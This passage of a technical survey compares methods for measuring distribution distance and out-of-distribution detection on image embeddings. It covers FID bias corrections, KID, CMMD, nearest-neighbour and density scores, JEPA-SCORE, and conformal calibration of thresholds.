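FID∞ can fail when the embedding has many dimensions, because its second term contains d³, where d is the number of dimensions. In a test with 5,000 dimensions, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the plug-in estimate averaged 37.9 and FID∞ averaged −9.1, although a distance can't be negative. Second-order extrapolation without VALE's weights gave 6.9, and RTD gave 4.9.

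For the ImageNet tests, Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of the seven generators. The true distances are unknown, so they used RTD estimates from 300,000 images as a stand-in and divided the other 250,000 into five blocks. The table gives the average error with 50,000 images. The encoders' features have different scales, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Encoder | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
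|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |
| DINOv2 | 6.943 | 1.582 | 1.257 | 1.357 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.055 |

A stand-in computed with RTD could favour RTD, but the best method for each encoder was the same when the stand-in was computed with FID∞ instead. With CLIP, the three corrected estimates are too close to tell apart with seven generators.

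With fewer images the choice matters far more. These are the errors for Inception:

| Images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

RTD becomes inaccurate at 10,000 images, probably because dividing them into batches leaves too few in each for 2,048 dimensions. Cancelling more terms of the bias doesn't always help, since third-order VALE had an error of 1.014 at 10,000. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for 50,000 images and VALE₂ for 10,000. VALE₂ could serve for both sizes, as it is only 0.026 worse than RTD at 50,000. All the calculations took two seconds or less on average, so producing the images takes most of the time.

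A different encoder can also reduce the number of images needed. Borji notes that FID usually needs more than 50,000 images, but that Stanislav Morozov and colleagues often got good estimates with fewer by using self-supervised features.

### Comparing sets with a kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets without estimating a covariance matrix. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are. The squared MMD is

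(average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result is near 0. The estimate is unbiased if the program never compares an embedding with itself, since self-comparisons would raise the averages within each set. Unlike a plug-in Fréchet distance, the estimate can be slightly negative.

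Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the kernel Inception distance (KID), which is the squared MMD of Inception embeddings with the kernel (xᵀy/d + 1)³. For a single feature it simplifies to

KID = 3(difference in means)² + 3(difference in mean squares)² + (difference in mean cubes)².

KID is therefore also sensitive to skewness, which the Fréchet distance doesn't measure. But it would still not detect the difference in the earlier example, where half the reference values were −1 and half were 1 while most of the batch was at 0, because the mean cubes match too.

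Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source. With 2,000 images, KID was essentially 0 but FID was large. With 10,000, FID had dropped to about 8.1 and was still falling. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated medical scans, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for the small collections typical of that field.

KID is unbiased, but Chong and Forsyth suggest that its relatively high variance has limited its use. Bińkowski and colleagues averaged KID over 100 random selections of 1,000 images each. The spread between selections helps the evaluator judge the estimate's precision. This is an advantage over FID, whose spread is small even when its bias is large.

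### CMMD and its bandwidth

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), and described it as unbiased and sample-efficient. *M3-Score* reports that in the *Rethinking FID* experiments, FID could contradict human judges, miss gradual improvements and even improve when the researchers distorted the images in certain ways, while CMMD behaved consistently.

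These experiments changed both the encoder and the distance, so some of the improvement on distorted images may come from CLIP alone. This is plausible because Stein and colleagues found that rankings depended more on the encoder than on the distance. The lack of bias, however, comes from MMD.

*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen kernel needs substantially more samples to detect a difference. For the Gaussian kernel, the choice is the bandwidth σ, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. In the example with values at −1 and 1, the squared MMD is 0.148 with σ = 1, so the kernel detects the mismatch that KID and the Fréchet distance miss. With σ = 10, it falls to about 0.00000002, because such a wide kernel treats all the values as similar and mostly compares the means. Random variation would hide a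 difference that small even with 50,000 samples.

If σ is much smaller than the usual distance between embeddings, nearly every similarity is close to zero, which also makes differences hard to detect. An evaluator can test her choice of σ by mixing images of the kind she wants to detect into a batch of ordinary ones and checking that the score rises clearly. CLIP also learned from natural images, as *M3-Score* points out, so even a well-chosen σ won't make CMMD suitable for every medical scan.

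Researchers are still proposing distances that need fewer samples. *What FID Hides* (2026) mentions one, MIND, which is based on the sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects both sets onto many directions and measures how far one set's values would have to move along each direction to match the other's. When the sets are the same size, this only requires sorting the values.

### Nearest-neighbour scores and the size of the reference set

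A score for single inputs needs only one test input, but it may need a large reference set. Adding reference images reduces the kNN distance r, which is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d) in the density formula. A reference set ten times as large reduces the distance by 68% if the embeddings vary in 2 dimensions, 11% in 20 and only 0.3% in 768. The embeddings may vary in far fewer than 768 dimensions.

With 20 dimensions, an image with a kNN distance of 0.50 against 5,000 photographs would have a distance of about 0.45 against 50,000 from the same source. Distances from reference sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Increasing k in proportion to the size of the reference set, in this case from 3 to 30, for example, keeps the distances roughly stable.

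A more serious problem with a small reference set is that it can leave out rare but valid images. Suppose one animal photograph in 10,000 shows a white tiger. A random reference set of 5,000 photographs has a 61% chance of containing none, and a new white tiger will then be as far from its neighbours as some foreign image might be. For k = 3, the set should contain at least three white tigers:

- With 30,000 photographs, the chance of this is about 58%.
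- With 100,000, it is 99.7%.
- With k = 50, she would need 500,000 photographs for just an even chance of fifty white tigers.

If an evaluator knows which rare groups matter, collecting extra examples of them takes fewer samples than enlarging the whole set. But the extra examples make those groups look more common than they are.

The rarity score behaves differently as the reference set grows. More reference images make the balls smaller, which lowers the scores, but there is no general reason to expect many more ordinary images to get a score. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n places among a reference image's neighbours, so it has a k/n chance of being one of the k nearest and falling inside that image's ball. Over all n balls, the new image therefore falls inside k of them on average, whatever n is.

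### Whitened scores on new images

Conformity needs the fewest samples because it depends only on the mean embedding. For embeddings of length 1, the mean of 1,000 images is typically within about 0.03 of the true mean, and the error in any one image's conformity is usually much smaller.

Whitened CLIP also needs the covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for 768 features. The mean squared norm of 908 given earlier for new images applies to 5,000 reference images. For normal data and n reference images, it is about

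768 × (n − 1)/(n − 770).

| Reference images | Mean squared norm, images used for the fit | Mean squared norm, new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 767 | 3,340 |
| 2,000 | 768 | 1,249 |
| 5,000 | 768 | 908 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 |
| 50,000 | 768 | 780 |

The inflation comes from dividing by estimated variances. Suppose two directions both have a true variance of 1, but the estimates are 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing the true variance by each estimate gives 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, even though the estimates average 1. In 768 dimensions, there are always some directions in which the reference images happened to vary very little. With 5,000 images, the smallest estimated variance is about 37% of the true value, and with 1,000 it is about 1.5%. With 768 images or fewer, at least one estimated variance is zero, and the method can't divide by it.

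The ranking of new images changes less than their scores do, because all of them go through the same fit. Comparing new images with those used for the fit is more misleading. With 5,000 reference images and normally distributed data, the AUROC between the two groups would be about 0.99, so a useless detector could look almost perfect. The norms of real CLIP embeddings vary more widely. If the squared norms of both groups were roughly bell-shaped, with the spread Betser and colleagues observed on MS-COCO, the same gap would give an AUROC of around 0.68, still well above 0.5.

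If an evaluator can't collect more images, she can keep fewer directions or add a small constant to every estimated variance. Both limit the effect of directions with almost no estimated variance, but they also make the score less sensitive to inputs that are unusual in those directions. A mixture with many components needs even more images.

### Likelihood and its training data

An input likelihood also needs only one test input, and the evaluator needs the reference images only to train the model. The CIFAR-10 models learned from 50,000 images, and a likelihood ratio with a background model requires a second round of training. If the reference set changes, the evaluator has to retrain the model, whereas a nearest-neighbour score only needs embeddings of the new reference images.

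Held-out images are needed here too, because Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model used about 240 more bits on average for an unseen CIFAR-10 image than for a training image.

The requirements below are rough guides based on the calculations and experiments above. For the Fréchet distances they assume Inception embeddings.

| Score | Test inputs | Reference examples | Effect of too few |
|---|---|---|---|
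| Input likelihood | 1 | A full training set, such as 50,000 small images | New ordinary images look unusual |
| kNN distance, rarity score | 1 | Enough to include several times k examples of each rare group | Rare valid images look foreign |
| Conformity | 1 | About 1,000 | Small errors in the mean |
| Whitened CLIP, 768 features | 1 | 10,000 or more | Norms of new images are too high |
| Mixture such as MovMF-CLIP | 1 | Many times the number of components | The mixture fits the reference images too closely |
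| Plug-in Fréchet distance | 50,000 or more | At least as many | The distance is too high |
| FID∞ or VALE₂ | 10,000 or more | 50,000 or more | Extrapolation magnifies noise |
| RTD | 30,000 or more, preferably 50,000 | 50,000 or more | The estimate can fail completely |
| KID | 1,000 to 2,000 or more | About as many | The estimate is noisy but not biased |
| CMMD | Depends on σ and the size of the difference | About as many | Real differences go undetected |

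## Comparing the scores on the same inputs

When Kim and Yoon tried to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, their flow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.026 and the similarity between embeddings had an AUROC of 0.995. The likelihood is a density computed on pixels, while the similarity is in effect a distance computed on an encoder's output. To find out whether the density or the pixels cause the failure, a study has to change one and keep the other fixed.

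### The same kind of model on pixels and on features

The clearest evidence comes from *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020), which studies RealNVP, a flow that resembles Glow and fails on house numbers in the same way.

As in Glow, each layer uses the values that it leaves unchanged to compute a shift t and a scale s for every other value v, which becomes

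(v + t) · exp(s).

A larger s raises the volume term, so training favours large values. But a large s also magnifies v + t, and the flow's final output has a low density far from zero. So a large s increases the likelihood only when −t predicts v well. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by 10 and still get an output of 1. If it is off by 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100, which adds another 2.3 to the log-likelihood for that one value.

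In many layers, the changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a chessboard pattern, so the layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. The scales were largest in backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which fits the earlier finding that simple images get high likelihoods.

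They then prevented the flow from using neighbouring pixels by making each layer predict one half of the picture from the other half. The first layer predicted poorly, but the later ones were almost perfect, even on digits. A network trained on clothing can't guess the top of a digit from the bottom, but the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

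Three further experiments suggest that density itself isn't the obstacle:

- When the researchers explicitly trained a flow to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, it could do so.
- When they kept the pixels but restricted the network that computes s and t, a flow trained on clothing became better at detecting digits.
- When they trained flows on high-level features from another network instead of pixels, OOD detection also improved.

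Their explanation is that the training objective only partly determines how a flow assigns probability to images outside the training set. A model with the highest possible likelihood would put all its density on the training images. Real flows fall far short of this, so some of their probability goes to other images. Moving that probability from house numbers to random noise wouldn't change the likelihood of the training images, so the model's design largely determines where it goes.

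This supports the view that errors in the fitted model cause the failure on house numbers. It doesn't answer Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates.

### Flows on an encoder's features

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) later built a practical detector by fitting a small flow to the features of an existing image classifier. The detector needs no OOD examples for training. With ImageNet as the reference and a collection of textures as the OOD images, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 after one pass through the training data, 7.8 percentage points above the best previous result.

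Textures are probably an easy case, since a network trained to recognise objects should place a close-up of woven cloth far from photographs of dogs and cars. Cook and colleagues claim strong results only for OOD images that are far from the reference set.

*Collaborative Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses features partly to save computation, because a flow on raw images has many parameters and takes a long time to train, which is impractical for a system with many separate tasks. Its encoder was trained without class labels, and a simple linear classifier on the features reached 90.2% accuracy on its own training data. This shows that the features contain information about the classes, but not that low-density images are unusual in a way a person would recognise.

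### Density and distance on the same features

The opposite test keeps the features fixed and replaces the density with a distance. Lee and colleagues adapted Glow to the 4,096 features that VGG16 computes for each portrait. They then compared the flow's negative log-likelihood with two nearest-neighbour scores:

| Images | Nearest-neighbour score | Correlation with negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
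| Real portraits | kNN distance | 0.928 |
| Generated portraits | Rarity score | 0.815 |

For real portraits, each score accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other. Likelihood computed on these features gives much the same ranking as a distance, whereas likelihood computed on pixels put house numbers and photographs in almost the reverse of the right order. An evaluator who already has good features should therefore expect a smaller change from replacing a distance with a flow than from replacing pixels with features.

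The table's second row differs from the first in both the images and the nearest-neighbour score, so either could explain the lower correlation for generated portraits. The second row also leaves out every portrait with an undefined rarity score. In the same paper, 31% of the faces from the unmodified generator fell outside the balls around real images, so the comparison may exclude nearly a third of them. The flow gives each of these faces a likelihood, but the correlation can't show whether that likelihood is sensible.

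A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scores agree when a program searches for extreme values of one of them. Lee and colleagues altered generated faces to lower the flow's likelihood as far as possible. The altered faces had an average rarity score of 18.99, compared with 18.88 for ordinary generated faces, though this comparison is only approximate because the two averages come from different starting faces. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original face raised the average to 21.11. The unrestricted search may have moved towards regions where the flow's density was low but the rarity score was not especially high.

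The full method, which also rewards variety, gives some evidence of what low density means. Lee and colleagues used a face-analysis program to count attributes before and after the search:

| Attribute | Real portraits | Starting faces | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not facing the camera | 39.0% | 44.8% | 54.3% |
| Brown hair | 19.8% | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| Wearing a hat | 8.1% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
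| Eyeglasses | 6.1% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Bald | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Hats and baldness became more common and brown hair less common, as expected if low density corresponds to rarity. Results for dogs were less consistent. Terriers made up only 9.1% of the real dogs, but the search reduced their share of the generated dogs from 9.6% to 7.7%.

### JEPA-SCORE

In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders trained as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) already contain a density, so there is no need to fit one. JEPAs learn to give altered copies of the same image predictable embeddings while keeping the embeddings of different images spread out. They count DINOv2 and CLIP-type models as JEPAs.

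To produce evenly spread outputs, an encoder has to stretch crowded regions more than sparse ones. Suppose, in one dimension, that 90% of inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly from 0 to 1 has to map the first interval to a length of 0.9 and the second to a length of 0.1. Its slopes in the two intervals are then 0.9 and 0.1, which are exactly the densities of the inputs there.

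For an image, the slope becomes a matrix J, the Jacobian, which records how much each number in the embedding changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of this matrix are the stretching factors along perpendicular directions, and

JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + …

A low score means the image is rare. The score resembles the volume term in a flow's likelihood. That likelihood also includes log p(z), but this is constant if the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere.

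JEPA-SCORE is therefore an estimate of density in pixel space, computed through an encoder, so it helps test whether every such density must fail as Glow's did. Balestriero and colleagues scored images from several collections and found that handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies had lower densities than ImageNet photographs, most clearly with encoders trained on larger datasets. By contrast, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives digits very high likelihoods. The paper reports histograms without AUROCs, but its results suggest that a pixel density can rank images sensibly if a suitable encoder computes it.

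On artificial data with a known density, JEPA-SCORE's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. For real photographs the true density is unknown, so the evidence is visual. Within several ImageNet classes, four encoders gave their highest and lowest scores to similar pictures, and often to the same ones. Birds in flight scored as common and perched birds as rare. This could reflect the old preference for simple images, because a flying bird often has plain sky behind it. But simplicity can't explain all the scores, because digits on plain black backgrounds scored low.

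The derivation assumes that training fully succeeded and that the embeddings are spread evenly. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's embeddings are off-centre, so they don't satisfy the second condition exactly. Different images can also share an embedding, and the encoder can overestimate the density of some of those images if it underestimates the density of others.

The score estimates how common an image is in the encoder's training data, with no separate reference set, so an evaluator can't use DINOv2's score to judge what is rare in her own collection. She would have to train an encoder on that collection, as *LeCellModel* does with gene-expression data. *LeCellModel* hides some of a cell's genes, randomly resamples the counts of others, and trains the encoder to give the altered copies matching outputs. A separate term in the training objective pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution,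 which the score requires.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the Jacobian has about 154 million entries.

### Generators that aim for rare images

Several research groups have built generators that deliberately produce low-density images. Their output is a good test for the scores, because different scores can be applied to the same pictures. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, used JEPA-SCORE with DINOv2 to compare four earlier methods with ordinary sampling from a diffusion model:

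- Vikash Sehwag and colleagues (2022) use a classifier to steer images away from the average features of their class. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method also penalises images that lie too far from the overall average of real data.
- Minority guidance (2024), by Soobin Um and colleagues, measures how much the model's estimate of the finished image changes when the model denoises it again. It steers towards large changes with the help of a trained classifier.
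- Um and Jong Chul Ye (2024) use the same idea without a classifier, as d'Audiffret and colleagues explain.
- Boost-and-Skip (2025) changes the random noise from which generation starts.

Park and Um's method, JEPA guidance, steers images towards a lower JEPA-SCORE. The table gives the average scores, and lower values mean rarer images.

| Method | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −221.67 | −102.01 |
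| Sehwag and colleagues | −138.71 | −71.82 |
| Minority guidance | −145.90 | −118.76 |
| Um and Ye | −171.85 | −114.94 |
| Boost-and-Skip | −202.89 | −125.77 |
| JEPA guidance | −300.79 | −241.62 |

On faces, all four earlier methods produced images that JEPA-SCORE rated as more typical than ordinary samples. On ImageNet, only the method of Sehwag and colleagues did. Boost-and-Skip did well on kNN distance, the local outlier factor and the rarity score in its own paper, so a method can do well on all three and still fail to lower JEPA-SCORE. Those three scores don't independently confirm one another, since they all depend on distances between nearby embeddings.

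Park and Um also compared the scores on CIFAR-10. The 25 rarest images by average kNN distance came from many classes. The 25 rarest by JEPA-SCORE were 60% birds and 24% planes, and many of them showed ostriches or stealth aircraft. The two lists use different reference data as well as different formulas. Kim and Yoon's house numbers were unusual relative to CIFAR-10, but an ostrich may have close neighbours in CIFAR-10 and still be rare among the 142 million images in DINOv2's training data. This disagreement gives evaluators a reason to decide which collection matters before choosing a score.

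The table isn't independent evidence that JEPA guidance works, because the method lowers the same score that the table reports. Park and Um's FID and precision figures have a similar problem, since their reference set consists of the images with the lowest JEPA-SCOREs.

A better test is whether the images are useful. Park and Um added generated faces to the training data of a classifier that predicts 40 facial attributes:

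| Added images | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.815 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary samples | 50,000 | 0.808 | 0.711 |
| Um and Ye | 50,000 | 0.822 | 0.724 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 50,000 | 0.819 | 0.723 |
| JEPA guidance | 30,000 | 0.824 | 0.731 |

Ordinary samples didn't help, but the images from Um and Ye's method and from Boost-and-Skip did, even though such images score as more typical than ordinary ones under JEPA-SCORE. They evidently contained something that the original training set lacked. JEPA guidance did slightly better with fewer images. The paper reports a larger advantage in F1, which combines precision and recall, but the F1 for its own method seems to have been calculated differently. That F1 matches the precision and recall in the table, while every other F1 is about 0.013 lower than its precision and recall imply.

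### Captions

Betser and colleagues compared Whitened CLIP with language models, which assign a probability to each word of a sentence given the words before it. They scored 5,000 MS-COCO captions with three text-only models (GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo) and two image-captioning models (BLIP and GIT). Whitened CLIP's scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.48 with the scores from these models, so each score accounts for only 11% to 23% of the variation in the other.

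Sentences that don't describe a picture had the lowest likelihoods under Whitened CLIP and the highest under GPT-2, with BLIP in between. Long captions had low likelihoods under the language models but average ones under Whitened CLIP. Replacing a word with a more specific one, such as "woman" with "bride" or "Jenny", also lowered the Whitened CLIP likelihood.

Two more tests measured how well each model separates ordinary captions from other text. One used sentences of similar length from general web pages, and the other used the same captions with every noun removed. The table gives the AUROC, which is high if the original captions are more likely than the alternatives.

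| Model | General text | Captions without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| OPT | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| BLIP | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| GIT | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Whitened CLIP | 0.999 | 0.94 |

The first test favours Whitened CLIP because its distribution describes only captions. The text-only models learned from general text, so there is no particular reason to expect them to assign captions a higher likelihood than other sentences.

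The result for missing nouns is more striking, but it has several weaknesses. The language models gave lower likelihoods to longer captions, so shortening a caption by removing its nouns may have raised its likelihood and hidden the damage. Betser and colleagues also computed the whitening from the MS-COCO set they used for testing, which gives the original captions an advantage over altered ones. Removing the nouns also removes nearly everything a picture could show, so the test doesn't establish that Whitened CLIP responds to grammar. Shuffling the words of each caption would test this better, because it damages the grammar but keeps the nouns.

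The comparison is also weak evidence about current language models, because the five models date from 2019 to 2022 and the researchers used only the likelihoods they assign. Someone checking captions today could ask a much more capable model whether a sentence is missing words, and GPT-2's AUROC of 0.43 doesn't measure how well that would work.

### Checking the scores against people

None of these comparisons shows whether people would find the highest-scoring inputs strange. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* comes closer by comparing a flow's density on OpenCLIP embeddings with how users reacted to images in competitions on Artbreeder, a website where people modify one another's pictures. In the paper's statistical model, an image one standard deviation more novel than average received about 4% more likes, but users chose it as the starting point for new images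 about 1% less often. The second result is weak because the model explained only 9% of the variation in how often users reused an image.

People presumably rarely give likes to meaningless pictures, so the first result suggests that low density isn't just a sign of failed generation. But a like doesn't mean the person found the picture strange, and the paper notes that telling innovative images from incoherent ones would require human ratings.

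This distinction is especially important for generated test inputs. Suppose an evaluator generates unusual photographs of dogs to find out where a classifier fails. If an image no longer shows a recognisable dog, misclassifying it isn't a real failure. Each image has to be valid as well as unusual, and a low density can't establish both. The evaluator can check validity automatically by accepting only images inside the balls around real ones, but Lee and colleagues showed that this also rejects some good images.

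Other automatic scores can disagree with each other. Park and Um compared three of them on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from captions. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption, while PickScore and ImageReward come from models trained to predict people's preferences. MinorityPrompt, another method for generating rare images, did slightly better than ordinary sampling on CLIPScore and ImageReward but worse on PickScore (21.32 against 21.49). Park and Um looked at the images and found that PickScore was better at detecting noise and visible defects, which the other two often missed.

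The evaluator can run a small study of her own. She should draw images from the whole range of scores, including those with an undefined rarity score, and ask several people whether each image is a valid picture of its subject and, separately, whether it is unusual. She can then compute an AUROC for each question to see how well the score predicts the answers. If it predicts invalid pictures better than unusual ones, the top of her ranking will consist mostly of broken images. She needs several people per image because such judgements vary, as they did for the impossible scenes of WHOOPS!.

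## Setting a threshold and checking that it holds

A raw cut-off for flagging inputs, such as a whitened norm of 31, is meaningful only for one encoder and one reference set. Converting the score into a probability with a Gaussian formula can be worse, as with Whitened CLIP. It is safer to compare each new score with the scores of ordinary images that were not used to build the scoring method.

### The conformal p-value

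The evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. Divide the ordinary examples at random into a reference set and a held-out set of n images.
2. Use only the reference set to fit the score and choose its settings.
3. Score the held-out images.
4. Score the new image, count the held-out scores that are at least as extreme, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 999 held-out images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The user flags the image if its p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

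If the new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50, however the scores are distributed. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives independent draws from one source as the standard case.

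Exchangeability fails if the evaluator also used the held-out images to fit the score, because new ordinary images then look more unusual than the held-out ones. It also fails if the held-out images came from last year's camera and the new ones come from this year's.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score that assigned random numbers would have valid p-values but flag unusual images no more often than ordinary ones. A p-value of 0.02 also doesn't mean that the image has a 2% chance of being ordinary.

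The evaluator needs a rule for ranking images whose rarity score is undefined. If these images all tie for most extreme, and a quarter of the held-out images have no score, no new image can get a p-value much below 0.25. Ordering the unscored images by kNN distance avoids this.

### An unlucky held-out set

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets that the evaluator might have drawn, but she has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how far the true false-alarm rate can stray. For a level α and a score without ties, it follows the distribution Beta(m, n + 1 − m), where m is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a level of 5%, this gives:

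| Held-out images | Range containing the true false-alarm rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for most individual held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out images and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. With these higher p-values, the evaluator misses more OOD images.

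### Why most flags can be wrong

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* reports an FPR95 of 48% for MovMF-CLIP on MS-COCO, which means that a threshold accepting 95% of ordinary inputs also accepts 48% of OOD ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, that threshold accepts 9,405 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs and 48 of the 100 OOD ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 52 | 48 | 100 |
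| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 547 | 9,453 | 10,000 |

Only 52 of the 547 flags (9.5%) are correct. At this threshold, even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain. If half of the inputs were OOD, 91% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both situations because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. The survey by Li and colleagues also lists AUPR, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds. But a published AUPR applies to the mix of inputs in that test, which often has a much higher share of OOD inputs than real use.

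A stricter level reduces the false alarms in proportion. A 0.5% level would flag about 50 ordinary inputs instead of 495. The evaluator has to use known OOD examples to measure how many of the 52 correct flags would remain, because that number can't be calculated from the FPR95.

### Testing many inputs

She can also choose the level according to how many inputs look unusual. The share of flags that are wrong is called the false discovery proportion, and its average over repeated use is the false discovery rate (FDR). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen value α for M inputs:

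1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/M.
3. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The p-values all depend on the same held-out images, so they aren't independent. If those images happen to have low scores, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

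The held-out set has to be large, though. With 10,000 inputs, an α of 10% and 999 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which qualifies only if k is at least 100. The procedure therefore flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 held-out images, it can flag as few as ten.

An FDR of 10% means that the proportion of flags that are wrong averages 10% across batches. Nine batches could have no wrong flags while every flag in the tenth is wrong. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the proportion itself instead of its average.

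Other common procedures fail, including Fisher's test, which multiplies the p-values of all the inputs to check whether any of them is OOD. Bates and colleagues showed that its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when samples are large and there are three new inputs for every held-out one. They also give a correction.

### Calibrating a distance between sets

A fixed cut-off is even less suitable for a Fréchet distance, because the plug-in bias depends on the batch size. *What FID Hides* measured the FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images and got 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. A cut-off of 10 would reject ordinary batches of 2,000 but accept a batch of 25,000 whose distance was four times the normal value.

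To avoid this, the evaluator can draw 99 batches of held-out ordinary images, each the same size as the new batch, and measure each batch's distance from the reference set. The formula for p is the same, with batches in place of images. If the new batch is ordinary, its distance estimate has the same bias as the other 99 estimates, so the bias doesn't affect its rank.

For batches of 1,000, this takes 99,000 held-out images. Reusing images in several batches makes the p-value approximate. Nalisnick and colleagues drew their calibration batches with replacement, which does little harm to an average likelihood, but repeating images within a batch raises the FID. In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), 50,000 generated bedroom images had an FID of 5.86, while 50 resamples of the same images averaged 6.14, with 95% of them between 6.03 and 6.22. Calibration batches with repeats would therefore make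 a new batch without repeats look too ordinary.

A permutation test needs fewer images:

1. Measure the distance between the new batch and a batch of ordinary images.
2. Pool the two batches, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Measure the distance between the groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times and compute p from the number of distances at least as large as the original.

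If both batches come from the same source, the original split is just another random split.

*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) ran the Fréchet distance this way with four encoders. The test gave at most two false alarms in 20 comparisons of unchanged data. With Inception and samples of 390, it detected a small shift in the mean in 13 of 20 trials, a collapse in variety in all 20, and missing groups in only 4 of 20 when the mean stayed the same.

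Calibration can't help when the distance doesn't detect a difference. *What FID Hides* built a two-peaked set with the same mean and covariance as the real images. At 2,000 images, its FID was 24.5, almost the same as the 24.3 for real images.

An evaluator with many batches, such as one per camera, can compare them all with a single reference set. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) do this in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* by scoring each image and comparing a chosen quantile of each batch's scores, such as the median, with the reference scores. They proved that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values controls the false discovery rate. In their simulations, the method found more of the changed batches than testing one random member of each. But it can miss a collapsed batch of near-identical faces if each face is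 ordinary.

### Combining scores

One score may respond to blur and another to unfamiliar subjects. Adding them directly would let the score with the larger numbers dominate, so the usual approach is to convert each one to a p-value first. These are the combined p-values from three standard methods for two scores of one image:

| Two p-values | Bonferroni | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
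| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The Bonferroni method doubles the smaller of the two p-values, so it suits images that are very unusual in one respect. Fisher's method multiplies the two p-values and adjusts the result. Stouffer's method converts them to positions on a normal curve and adds those, so an ordinary score can cancel an unusual one. Stouffer's method suits images that are slightly unusual in both respects.

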